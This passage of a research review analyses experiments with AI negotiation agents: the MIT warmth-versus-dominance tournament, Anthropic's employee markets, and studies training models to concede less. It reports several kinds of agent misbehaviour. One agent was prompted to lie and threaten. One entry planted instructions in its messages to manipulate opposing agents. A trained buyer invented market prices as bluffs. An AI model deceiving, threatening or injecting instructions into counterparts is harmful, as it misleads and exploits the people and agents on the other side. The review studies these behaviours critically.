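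The two scores together explain at most 1% of the variation in value claimed between individual negotiations, where the opponent and chance also matter. The scores matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of opponents. In the two contracts, a warmth score 50 points higher was associated with a gain slightly larger than the standard deviation of the agents' averages.

### Gains per completed deal

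The results change when impasses are left out, as the next table shows for the same 50-point differences.

| Agent's own result in completed deals | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Table | −$6 ± 4 | about 0 ± $2 |
| Chair | −$1 ± 2 | +$4 ± 2 |
| Employment | −33 ± 28 points | +28 ± 25 points |
| Rental | −90 ± 31 points | +10 ± 24 points |

Dominant agents gained slightly more per completed deal in the chair and employment scenarios. The gain was four dollars for the chair, or 5% of the bargaining zone, and 28 points for the employment contract, or a little over 1% of what an agent typically earned from an agreed contract. Dominance made no reliable difference in the table and rental scenarios.

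Warm agents got less per deal in three scenarios and about the same in the fourth, so their advantage came entirely from reaching more deals. The published game of "Mr. Nice Guy", an agent that scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, shows how a warm agent can give money away. As the seller, it asked for $100 for a chair. The buyer said a local store had a similar chair for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, but the seller lowered its price to $90. It eventually sold the chair for $80, the midpoint of the zone.

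Warm agents could have averaged less per deal without conceding more to the same opponents, because the average depends on which opponents close a deal. Suppose seven of ten buyers would give any seller $40 of surplus, and the other three would give $15, but only to a warm seller. A cold seller closes seven deals and averages $40 per deal, or $28 over all ten negotiations. A warm seller closes all ten and averages $32.50, even though the seven buyers who dealt with both sellers gave each of them $40. For the same reason, the gains of dominant agents could partly reflect which opponents were willing to close a deal with them.

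The higher deal rate also explains most of warmth's effect on the other two outcomes, total value created and ratings of the other side, so it largely accounts for warmth's success on all four measures. Once the agents had agreed on a contract, warmth made no reliable difference to the total value they created, and dominance reduced it by less than half a percent. This comparison is less certain because its sample sizes are larger than the number of deals implied elsewhere in the paper. Ratings followed the same pattern. In the two sales, agents rated the other side about 5.7 on average after a deal, with hardly any variation, and the overall averages imply a rating of about 3.4 after an impasse.

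The team also estimated how an agent's result depended on its opponent's prompt. An extra 50 points of dominance in the opponent lowered an agent's result by about $4 per completed chair deal, 35 points per employment contract and 23 points per rental contract. GPT-4o-mini therefore conceded a little more to dominant opponents. Over all negotiations in every scenario, an agent gained more from its opponent's warmth than from the same amount of its own. For the chair, an extra 50 points of warmth in the opponent added about $4.50 to the agent's result, compared with $3 for the agent's own warmth.

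### Two sellers who both asked for $150

The agent "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to disregard fairness and to lie, make threats and use personal attacks if necessary. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed.

In its published game as the seller of the chair, it answered an opening bid of $100 by asking for $150. The buyer offered $125, which was more than the store's price. The seller mocked the idea of meeting in the middle, asked for $140 and revealed its true outside option, which was to sell the chair to the store for $40. The buyer did not use this information and bid $120. The seller called this laughable and stayed at $140, and the buyer left to buy from the store. By refusing $125, the seller gave up $85 over its outside option, more than the entire bargaining zone.

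The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" also told it to make an extreme first offer and get as much as it could. But the prompt put rapport above everything and told the agent to ask about the other side's wishes, agree with criticism and use what it learned to bargain. MIT Sloan reports that it did well on all four outcomes.

In its published game, the friendly agent also played the seller and opened at $150. It asked what the buyer had liked about the store's chair and how it planned to use this one, praised its idea of putting the chair in the living room, and came down in steps to $126, with a small cushion included. The buyer accepted, although the store's price was $6 lower. So both buyers were willing to pay more than the chair was worth to them, but only the friendly seller closed the deal. The sellers faced different opponents, and the researchers chose these games as illustrations, so the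 games are not a controlled comparison.

A prompt that combines warmth and dominance seems to get roughly the sum of their separate effects. When the team added a term for the combination to its regressions, the estimates gave little sign of an extra benefit. The success of "Therapist 2.0" therefore does not show that the two traits reinforce each other.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied mainly on preparation. Its prompt told it to privately analyze its role, its priorities, the other side's likely interests and an acceptable price range, then plan its opening and concessions before replying. It ranked first for points in the contracts, second for the other side's ratings and third for value created. In a published game over a chair, it could get $40 from the store but planned to go no lower than $100, and it sold at that price, capturing 75% of the surplus. At one point it mistakenly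 accepted a $100 bid that the buyer had already replaced with a lower one, then asked for $110. Another entry claimed a lot of value by putting instructions in its messages that manipulated the opposing agents, though those agents rated it poorly.

### Walking away from a ruthless opponent

The other agents did not simply yield to the ruthless "The Art of the Deal", since some of its negotiations ended in impasse. Had they given in every time, it would have been one of the highest earners. Some games against the insulting GPT-4 persona of 2024 also ended without a deal. Impasses can greatly reduce an agent's earnings. Deal rates for the chair ranged from 40% to 86% across agents, and an agent with a 40% deal rate would have needed 86% of the surplus in every deal to match the average agent's earnings.

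However, an impasse does not show that the other agent bargained firmly. The buyer who walked away from "The Art of the Deal" had already conceded too much, offering more than its own limit two turns earlier. It then refused a price $20 above the store's, which was correct by any benchmark and may have had nothing to do with the seller's insults.

Tone could still matter in other games. Warm agents thanked their opponents more and asked more questions, and both behaviors were associated with more deals. Dominant agents had longer negotiations, with about two more messages for every 50 points of dominance, and longer negotiations failed more often. But a wide gap between the two sides' positions could cause both the length and the failure. Because wording and prices varied together, the tournament cannot show whether hostility makes agents leave.

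Walking away was also often a mistake. About a third of negotiations in the chair scenario failed, although a deal was always possible. In the rental scenario, 37% failed, and an agent that walked away got 500 points, compared with an average of about 2,740 from an agreed contract. Some of these agents would have earned more by conceding further.

Other agents must also have traded at prices worse than their outside options, as the buyer from "Therapist 2.0" did. For the used table, the average results imply a bargaining zone $100 wide. If every price had fallen inside that zone, the standard deviation of gains in completed deals could not have exceeded $50, but it was about $63.

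These errors may be specific to GPT-4o-mini, which also missed many available deals in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, while stronger models closed nearly all of them. If opponents accepted any price better than their outside option, a ruthless agent would lose fewer deals and might come out ahead. The tournament used only one underlying model, so it cannot show whether newer models would walk away from "The Art of the Deal", negotiate a lower price or pay what it asked.

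### The entrants' choices

Warmth was not randomized across prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped them. "Therapist 2.0" had an explicit rule to accept any deal better than its outside option and refuse any worse one. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions never to settle and to double down when cornered. These rules could produce very different deal rates even if both agents used the same tone. Low-warmth prompts also included careless ones such as "Loser", which makes coldness look worse than it may be.

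Warmth and dominance may also have been correlated, because an entrant who believed pressure works had less reason to write about empathy. If few prompts were both dominant and warm, the regression has little data for separating their effects. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for each agent's repeated appearances, but this cannot correct for prompt features they did not measure. A stronger design would add the same few friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts and change nothing else.

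The results also depend on which agents entered. In MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Vaccaro says that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best. After seeing how their first agents performed, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant for the final. But the contest also rewarded agents for good ratings from the other side and for short negotiations, so entrants had reason to write agents that were friendlier or less patient than ones built only to make money. A ruthless agent might do better against agents that strongly need a deal, and worse against agents that leave at the first threat.

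MIT Sloan compares the result with political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which cooperative strategies succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each pair of players in Axelrod's tournaments met repeatedly and could punish a betrayal in later rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single negotiations between agents with no memory of earlier ones, so walking away from a ruthless opponent could not change how it bargained the next time.

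## Aggressive instructions in two employee markets

The agents in the MIT tournament bargained over imaginary chairs and contracts. Anthropic has run two markets in which its Claude models traded things that its employees actually owned. In the first (*Project Deal*, Anthropic, 2026), participants told their agents how hard to bargain. In the second (*Project Swap*, Anthropic, 2026), the researchers changed the agents' instructions. Both experiments also varied the model, so they can be used to compare the effects of tougher instructions and a better model.

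### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office joined a week-long market for their unwanted belongings. Each had a $100 budget, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent trading for them should behave. One participant wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were coworkers. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. These answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

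Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, with the same people and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus versions was the real market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which version was real only after completing a survey about all four. No goods changed hands in the two mixed markets, so the comparison between Opus and Haiku is based on simulated sales of real belongings.

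The experiment assigned models at random, so the same person could have an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, with the same goods to sell and the same instructions. A consistent difference between the two agents is good evidence about the models. But participants chose their own bargaining instructions and kept them in all four markets, so the experiment never offered the same item both with and without an aggressive instruction.

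### A gain of six dollars that disappeared

The team had Claude read all the interviews and judge whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items sold by those who had asked for it went for about $6 more than other people's, which looks like a large benefit from aggressive bargaining in a market where the median price was $12.

But these participants had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to $0.95 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more per item than other buyers, a difference that was also not significant.

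The adjustment is reasonable if the aggressive participants owned better things. Someone selling a good snowboard will ask for and get more than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls, however their agent behaves. The adjustment is less suitable if the aggressive participants asked for more than others would have asked for the same goods. As Anthropic describes it, the adjusted comparison measures how much of the range between a seller's minimum price and asking price the agent captured. Suppose two people own identical lamps and would each accept as little as $10. One asks for $20 and gets $15, and the other asks for $32 and gets $21. Both agents captured half of the range, so this measure shows no advantage for the second seller, even though they earned $6 more.

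The adjusted result therefore concerns only the instruction to the agent, not the asking price. Asking for more may still help, and the earlier experiments on opening offers give some reason to think it does. An independent valuation of the goods would show how much of the $26 reflected their quality rather than their owners' ambition.

The adjusted figure is also odd because Anthropic reports it in dollars, although the regression is described as predicting a fraction of a price range. Either the description or the unit must be wrong, so this figure deserves less confidence than the others.

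### No significant effect and no effect

A result is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A higher p-value does not show that the effect is zero, because a small or noisy sample can easily miss an effect that would matter to a buyer or seller.

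The p-values also roughly indicate how large the effects could be. For aggressive buyers, the p-value of 0.778 means the estimate of $0.56 is about 0.28 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore about $2, and a 95% range extends about $3.90 on either side of the estimate. The table uses the same approximation for the other results.

| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
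|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller, price after adjustment | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus seller, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | 0 to +13 points |
| Opus seller, price for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
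| Opus buyer, price for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The data are consistent with an aggressive instruction saving buyers up to $3.30 per item or costing them up to $4.50, both large amounts in this market. For sellers, the range runs from a small loss to a gain of $2.70, which is as much as the estimated benefit of having Opus.

The experiment shows that the model mattered, but it is weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that "model quality mattered much more" than instructions. The effects of the seller's model and the seller's instructions on price differ by $1.73. If the estimates are treated as independent, that difference is about 1.1 standard errors and the corresponding one for buyers is about 1.4, and differences of that size often arise by chance.

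The experiment's design made the instructions harder to study. The team could compare the prices that Opus and Haiku agents obtained for the same item, but it could compare aggressive buyers only with other buyers who had dealt with the same seller, and one might have bought a book and another a bicycle. Claude may also have put some people in the wrong group when it read their interviews, which would tend to hide a real effect.

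Another explanation is that the agents did not follow their instructions. Anthropic doubts this because some agents followed unusual instructions closely. A participant named Rowan asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its listings and negotiations. But talking in a certain style is easier than bargaining in one. Rowan's agent was shopping for a bicycle and announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a worn folding bike for $75. Rowan's agent pleaded poverty and bid $55, the seller proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. An agent told to be ruthless could similarly use tough language and still settle in the middle.

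The overall finding is also in tension with earlier research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which, Anthropic notes, found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

### What a stronger model earned

A regression on all 782 deals in the four markets estimated how each side's model affected the price. It compared each item's price in one market with the same item's price in the others, so the estimates don't depend on which model happened to sell the more expensive items. With the other side's model held constant, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers.

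These effects are a little over a fifth of the median price. The mean price, $20.05, is a better comparison for an average effect because a few expensive items can pull both averages up. The gains are about 13% and 12% of the mean. The same item sells for $5.13 more, the sum of the two effects, when Opus sells to Haiku (the best pairing for the seller) than when Haiku sells to Opus (the worst).

In Anthropic's unadjusted averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The regression attributes only $2.45 to the buyer's model, so differences in the items sold probably explain much of the gap.

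If every participant moved from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the average price would rise by only $0.23. The price advantage of a stronger model depends on the other side having a weaker one.

In some experiments, negotiators who got better prices also lost more deals, but this did not happen with Opus. In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent (p = 0.001). The average participant in the real market took part in 5.4 deals. More deals are not always better for the person, though. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

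A higher price need not mean that an Opus agent made smaller concessions. The same laboratory-grown ruby was sold in two of the markets. In one, an Opus agent asked for $60, and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65. In the other, a Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down to $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference, and competition between buyers accounted for some of the rest. The cowboy paid $65 for the folding bike, but $38 when a Haiku agent was selling it.

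Anthropic warns that the regression may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, since the deals were not random. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once with an Opus seller and once with a Haiku seller, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). This comparison removes differences between the items but not between the buyers each agent found, so this market can't show whether Opus bargained harder or found keener buyers. Both are equally useful to the owner, but a test of whether a model yields to pressure has to separate them.

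### Participants who did not notice

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not rate their deals as less fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a 7-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

The fairness averages may hide the effect of Opus agents' prices. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent's high prices as a seller would push the ratings one way and its low prices as a buyer would push them the other way, so the effects would cancel out in an average for all Opus deals.

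The survey also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic rightly says this does not differ significantly from an even split. But with only 28 people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 40% to almost 80%, which means many people may have noticed a difference in the overall result.

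They may well have missed the difference in price. A few dollars on a used item is easy to overlook, and someone ranking whole sets of trades will probably care more about whether the agent found a bicycle than about what it paid. The finding still matters for anyone who uses an agent. A person whose agent concedes too much is unlikely to discover this from one completed deal, because the deal doesn't show what price a better agent would have obtained.

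### Trading books under two instructions

Project Swap, published in September 2026, replaced the general market with a simpler exchange. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then promoted the books, haggled and arranged swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with something they would enjoy. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on a Swedish news site, reports 201 participants.

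The agents traded without money, so a concession meant accepting a book that suited the agent's owner less well. Anthropic had every participant rank ten books to measure how well the agents represented them. It then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which can show how the same people would have fared with other agents. Project Deal could make this comparison for models but not for instructions.

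According to Realtid, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score six times as much, by about 0.12. If the scale ran evenly from a person's last choice among ten books to their first, each place would be worth 0.11. The stronger model would then have moved a person up by about one place, and ruthlessness by less than a fifth of a place.

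NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted books their owners liked less so that every participant would get one. The small difference in overall results suggests that such trades were rare or that the owners ranked those books only slightly lower.

This is poor evidence of weakness under pressure, because the cooperative agents had instructions to consider other people's wishes. An agent that took a less suitable book so that someone else could have a better one was following those instructions. The exchange may even have benefited the group, since tastes differ and one person's small loss can be another's large gain. The 0.02 measures only how the two types of agent fared relative to each other, not how either would do among its own kind. Ruthless agents might lose their advantage without cooperative agents to give way to them.

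The agents' limited knowledge of their owners could also have reduced the value of hard bargaining. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Suppose a ruthless agent always gets the book it ranks higher of two. If the 61% applies to that pair, its owner prefers that book 61 times in 100 and the other 39 times, so the net benefit is 22 in 100. Anthropic similarly concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, and that the trading itself went well.

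The stronger model faced the same difficulty and still produced a larger gain. It may have bargained better, or it may have guessed a reader's taste more accurately from the same conversation. As with the ruby, the owner's better result is not enough to tell which.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, whereas ruthless agents were slightly ahead in the book exchange. Part of this difference may arise because hard bargaining is less risky when other partners are available. In the book exchange, an agent whose negotiation failed could try someone else, and its owner still had a book. In the tournament, each failed negotiation counted against the agent, and it could not take the same chair to another buyer. The instructions also differed. Cooperative agents in the book exchange had a duty to other participants, while a warm agent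 in the tournament could be friendly purely for its own benefit.

Anthropic now has to decide how much agents that act for its customers should consider the other side. According to NDTV Profit, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that the company was consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for such agents.

### Colleagues, small sums and one family of models

In both experiments, the choice of model made a measurable difference, while aggressive instructions had a small effect or no detectable effect. Both took place among colleagues who would see each other again. The Project Deal participants were volunteers, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. A person who tells an agent to "negotiate hard" with a coworker over a $12 item is asking for much milder behaviour than a company that instructs its agent to deceive a supplier.

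The stakes were also small, and a difference of $2.68 on a second-hand item does not establish that a stronger model would gain a similar percentage on a car or a salary. For those negotiations, people would probably give their agents more detailed instructions and check an offer before accepting it.

Claude models negotiated on both sides in both markets. If aggressive instructions earned little, the opposing Claude agents may have been good at resisting pressure, or the aggressive ones may have applied little of it. Using a scripted opponent with a fixed level of aggression, or models from other developers, would help separate these possibilities. Anthropic sells Opus and Haiku and charges more for Opus, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a stronger model gets better deals. The random assignment in Project Deal makes that finding more credible, but a replication by outside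 researchers would be more convincing.

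## Does the concession come from training?

In both of Anthropic's employee markets, changing the model made a clearer difference than telling it to bargain hard. But models differ in size, pretraining text and post-training, and the markets cannot show which of these matters. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the concessions to post-training. They argue that developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and eager for consensus, and that these habits make an assistant give in too easily when it represents one side against another. This is plausible, but at least three other explanations fit the same behaviour.

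### Four explanations for early concession

Post-training often rewards answers that people like. An opponent's message often reaches the model in the same form as a user's request, so the model may try to satisfy its opponent as it would a user. If this is why models give in, a model should concede more after post-training than before. Models that are more sycophantic, or more prone to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, should also concede more, both as buyers and as sellers.

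A model could also have learned to concede from human text, before any post-training. People often split the difference, and GPT-4 did roughly the same in the 2024 price negotiations. If models learn to concede this way, a model trained only to predict text should bargain much like the people in its data.

Models may also concede because they lack skill. A model that cannot estimate its opponent's limit may pay too much even if it has no tendency to please. Such a model should reject good deals as well as accept bad ones. It should also improve with better information, as two strong models did in TERMS-Bench when given the opponent's real limit.

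The concessions may instead come from the prompt. If the instructions omit what a deal is worth or what happens without one, a model can reasonably interpret the task as calling for a quick compromise. If this is the cause, stating the stakes and limits should make the same model concede less, without retraining.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Training a model to bargain better does not easily show which ones are, because the training could either remove a habit of agreeing or teach a skill the model never had.

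### Imitation and reward in a camping game

Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a training method called SocialRL on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba that had already been post-trained as an assistant. They trained separate copies on six tasks: two games about dividing items, two about haggling over a price, one about a job contract and one about scheduling a meeting.

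Hua and colleagues' figures on over-concession come from only one of these tasks, CaSiNo, in which two campers divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each camper privately values its top priority at 5 points a package, its second at 4 and its third at 3, so a camper who took everything would score 36. Their example of over-concession is a camper who asks for all three packages of food and, after one refusal, asks for only one. They don't formally define an over-conceding game.

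One copy of the model was trained to imitate example negotiations, and another was trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended only on how the game ended.

| | Over-conceding games | Polite messages | Messages with firm commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation training | 17.3% | 16% | 1% |
| Imitation | 29.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Reward | 13.6% | 59% | 11% |

The 29.4% and 13.6% rates come from two copies trained separately from the same starting model, not from a rise and then a fall during one training run.

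Imitation training scores a model on how closely its output matches the example, regardless of how the output affects the deal. So the model can learn that negotiators make concessions without learning when a concession is worth making. Hua and colleagues give much the same explanation.

The reward, by contrast, depends on the cost. If z is a camper's score as a fraction of 36, the reward is

r = (S(z) − S(0)) / (S(1) − S(0)), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − m)/0.2))

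S is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point m, the best score the camper could get from an efficient division in which neither camper would prefer the other's packages. If one camper ranks food first and firewood last, and the other has the opposite ranking, m for the first camper is 23/36, which it gets from all the food and two packages of water. The table shows what this camper would lose from different concessions if it had also asked for one package of firewood.

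| Final division | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 food, 2 water, 1 firewood | 26 | 0.69 |
| The same without the firewood | 23 | 0.56 |
| The same with one food package fewer | 21 | 0.48 |
| The same with two food packages fewer | 16 | 0.29 |

Over many games, training on this reward reduces how often the model makes concessions that give up a lot of value, while still allowing smaller ones. The trained model did concede mainly on its lowest priority, and the share of games in which it strongly preserved its own value rose from 17.3% to 24.2%.

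However, over-concession fell by only 3.7 percentage points. If each rate came from 150 games, the number per task in the paper's final benchmark, that fall would be less than one standard error, while the rise under imitation would be about two and a half standard errors.

The model trained by imitation made excessive concessions more often than the reward-trained model, even though the reward-trained model was far more polite. Friendliness and willingness to concede are therefore separable, so evidence that post-training makes models friendlier is not evidence that it makes them more willing to concede.

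### Lower opening bids and invented prices

In Craigslist, a game about the price of second-hand goods, imitation made the model tougher. The table shows the buyer's average offers on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the seller's listed price. In the last column, the listed price counts as the buyer's limit because the buyer earns nothing at that price.

| | First offer | Second offer | Fourth offer | Share of room conceded by the fourth offer |
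|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation training | +0.04 | +0.35 | +0.45 | 43% |
| Imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 52% |
| Imitation, then reward | −1.48 | −0.73 | +0.01 | 60% |

Hua and colleagues describe the fully trained buyer as conceding more slowly, but it gave up more ground than the original model, both in money and as a share of its room. It got better prices because it opened so low that its fourth offer was still only at its target. (The later averages can cover only games that lasted that long.)

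Reward training without imitation failed in this game. The original model opened below its target in only 3% of games, so it rarely tried the strategy the reward would have reinforced. Imitation therefore taught agreement in one game and bold openings in another, so the examples probably mattered more than the training method.

The examples also taught the buyer to cite market prices, which appeared in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after imitation. The game supplies no information about comparable goods, so the model invented some of these prices, a form of bluffing that Hua and colleagues list as a limitation. The reward used in later training depended only on the final price, so it did nothing to discourage false claims. A buyer is worse off when it reveals its own target, and imitation cut the share of messages that did so from 52.7% to 1.0%. A developer who wants an agent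 to keep its limits private without lying would have to penalize false claims separately.

In the scheduling task, reward training taught the model to refuse the worst meeting times. Before this training, a copy trained only on a price game arranged a meeting in 92% of games, but 63% of all games were worth nothing to the person it represented. After the training, the model arranged a meeting in 74% of games, and 35% of all games were worth nothing. A failed negotiation also scores zero, so these figures imply that the model accepted the worst available time in about 55% of games before the training and about 9% after it.

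Training a model on one task raised its scores on some of the other tasks and lowered them on others. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on Craigslist raised the score on Marketplace, the other price game, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on the job contract raised the scores on four of the other five tasks by between 0.01 and 0.07. But training on Marketplace lowered the job contract score from 0.479 to 0.371, and training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. A single model trained on all six tasks in turn averaged 0.627, compared with 0.389 for the original model, so one model could become better at negotiating overall. The drops are some evidence that the concessions don't come from a single habit of giving in, since removing that habit in one task should have helped in the others. This evidence is not conclusive, because training on one task can also overwrite skills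 that another needs.

Without any of this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 in Marketplace, where a score of 1 means taking the entire surplus. GPT-5.5 is also an assistant shaped by post-training, so post-training does not inevitably make a model a soft negotiator.

Another of the team's experiments supports the skill explanation. The original model identified its opponent's preferences with about 62% accuracy but predicted the opponent's next action with only 54% accuracy. The team then trained copies of it to imitate examples by GPT-5.2 that included explicit predictions of the opponent's response. This raised prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the average score in four games from 0.454 to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for imitation without the predictions. Trained versions that predicted the opponent's actions better also earned more, while how well they identified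 its preferences made little difference. This fits the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, where agents with information about the other side's preferences still traded badly.

### Reward-trained sellers at four sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes, made by Google, to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. Each seller's score measured how much the contract was worth to it, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, with −0.3 for no deal. Training rewarded this score, with small deductions for malformed or slow negotiations. They then tested every seller on the same 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which it had not faced in training.

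The two training columns show runs with different learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model. One run had 104 updates, and the other had 56 at three times the learning rate.

| Size (billions of effective parameters) | Before reward training | Ordinary rate | Tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
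| 31 | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the ordinary rate, the gain grew with model size, from zero for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate produced gains at every size, so the smallest model's failure to improve was partly due to the settings. The effect of size alone remains uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger ones.

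These scores measure the contract's value, not how fast the seller conceded, but the sellers' opening messages give some idea of what changed. The seller always spoke first, with a prompt to start conversationally. Before reward training, the sellers named a specific term in their first message in 0.4% to 26% of games, so they usually left the first concrete offer to the buyer. After training at the tripled rate, the 12-billion model named terms in 77% of its openings and the 31-billion model in nearly all. The contracts proposed in these openings were worth about 0.75 to the seller, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. Bold openings cannot fully explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion model gained the most and named terms in only 21% of its openings.

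Claude Sonnet 5 also played the seller and scored 0.515, while the buyers it faced, half of them copies of itself, averaged about 0.66. A general tendency to agree would weaken a model in both roles, so it explains this gap poorly. A better explanation is that the prompt led sellers to give up the first offer.

General ability does not explain the results well either. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which scored 0.504, did no better as sellers than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model before its reward training. If lack of skill is the problem, the missing skill must be specific to bargaining, and models with stronger general ability can lack it too.

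Reward training also does not always have the same effect. At the ordinary rate, the smallest seller closed fewer deals but on better terms. Tabacof and Joglekar contrast this with the models that Bergemann and colleagues trained to bargain over a price, which came to close more deals but captured less of the surplus.

The researchers also trained a copy of the smallest model at ten times the ordinary rate. In its failed negotiations, this seller kept making counteroffers without conceding, and more than half of all its messages began with "I appreciate". It gained 0.112 over the original model against GPT-5.6-Terra but showed no reliable gain against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training reward depended on its opponents as well as its goal, and because those opponents were all GPT models, it learned a stubborn style that worked against that family of buyers.

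### Better results without new training

If post-training left a model with a fixed way of bargaining, changing the prompt should make little difference. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tests this with models acting as buyers of consumer goods. Each buyer's score is a weighted sum of its share of the surplus, how far it moved the price from the seller's opening price towards the seller's cost, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. The team set the weights using the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

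One group of buyers received a standard prompt, and another received a prompt with feedback based on this score. A third version of the model learned to imitate model-to-model negotiations that people had preferred. The results are for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

| | One product: score | One product: deal rate | Several products: score | Several products: deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
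| Standard prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| Feedback in the prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Imitation of preferred negotiations | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

With several products on offer, feedback raised the score about nine tenths as much as imitation did, without changing the model. In quoted examples from another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the standard prompt led to vague tactics such as feigning disinterest. With feedback, the buyer estimated the seller's cost and calculated what a price of $450 would be worth. The improvement came from a clearer goal and some arithmetic, which favours the explanations based on prompts and skill. However, the score does not measure concession, and part of the gain reflects more deals and better-matched products.

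The paper also describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, then $475, then $450, and later returned to $480. This looks more like a failure to keep track of its own position than excessive agreeableness, since an overly agreeable buyer would move steadily towards the seller.

### Personality prompts

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave copies of GPT-4 Turbo high or low levels of the Big Five personality traits. When a disagreeable player and an agreeable one reached a deal to divide $100, the disagreeable player got $67 on average if it moved first and $59 if it moved second. But disagreeable players often failed to reach a deal, so more agreeable players earned more overall. When the players divided several goods that they valued differently, the disagreeable player's advantage largely disappeared.

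A newer study, *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), found an even larger effect on deals. Pairs of agents bargained over consumer products, and the disagreeable prompt described each agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

| Deal rate | No personality prompt | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
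|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% or 40% (the paper gives both) | 60% | 0% |

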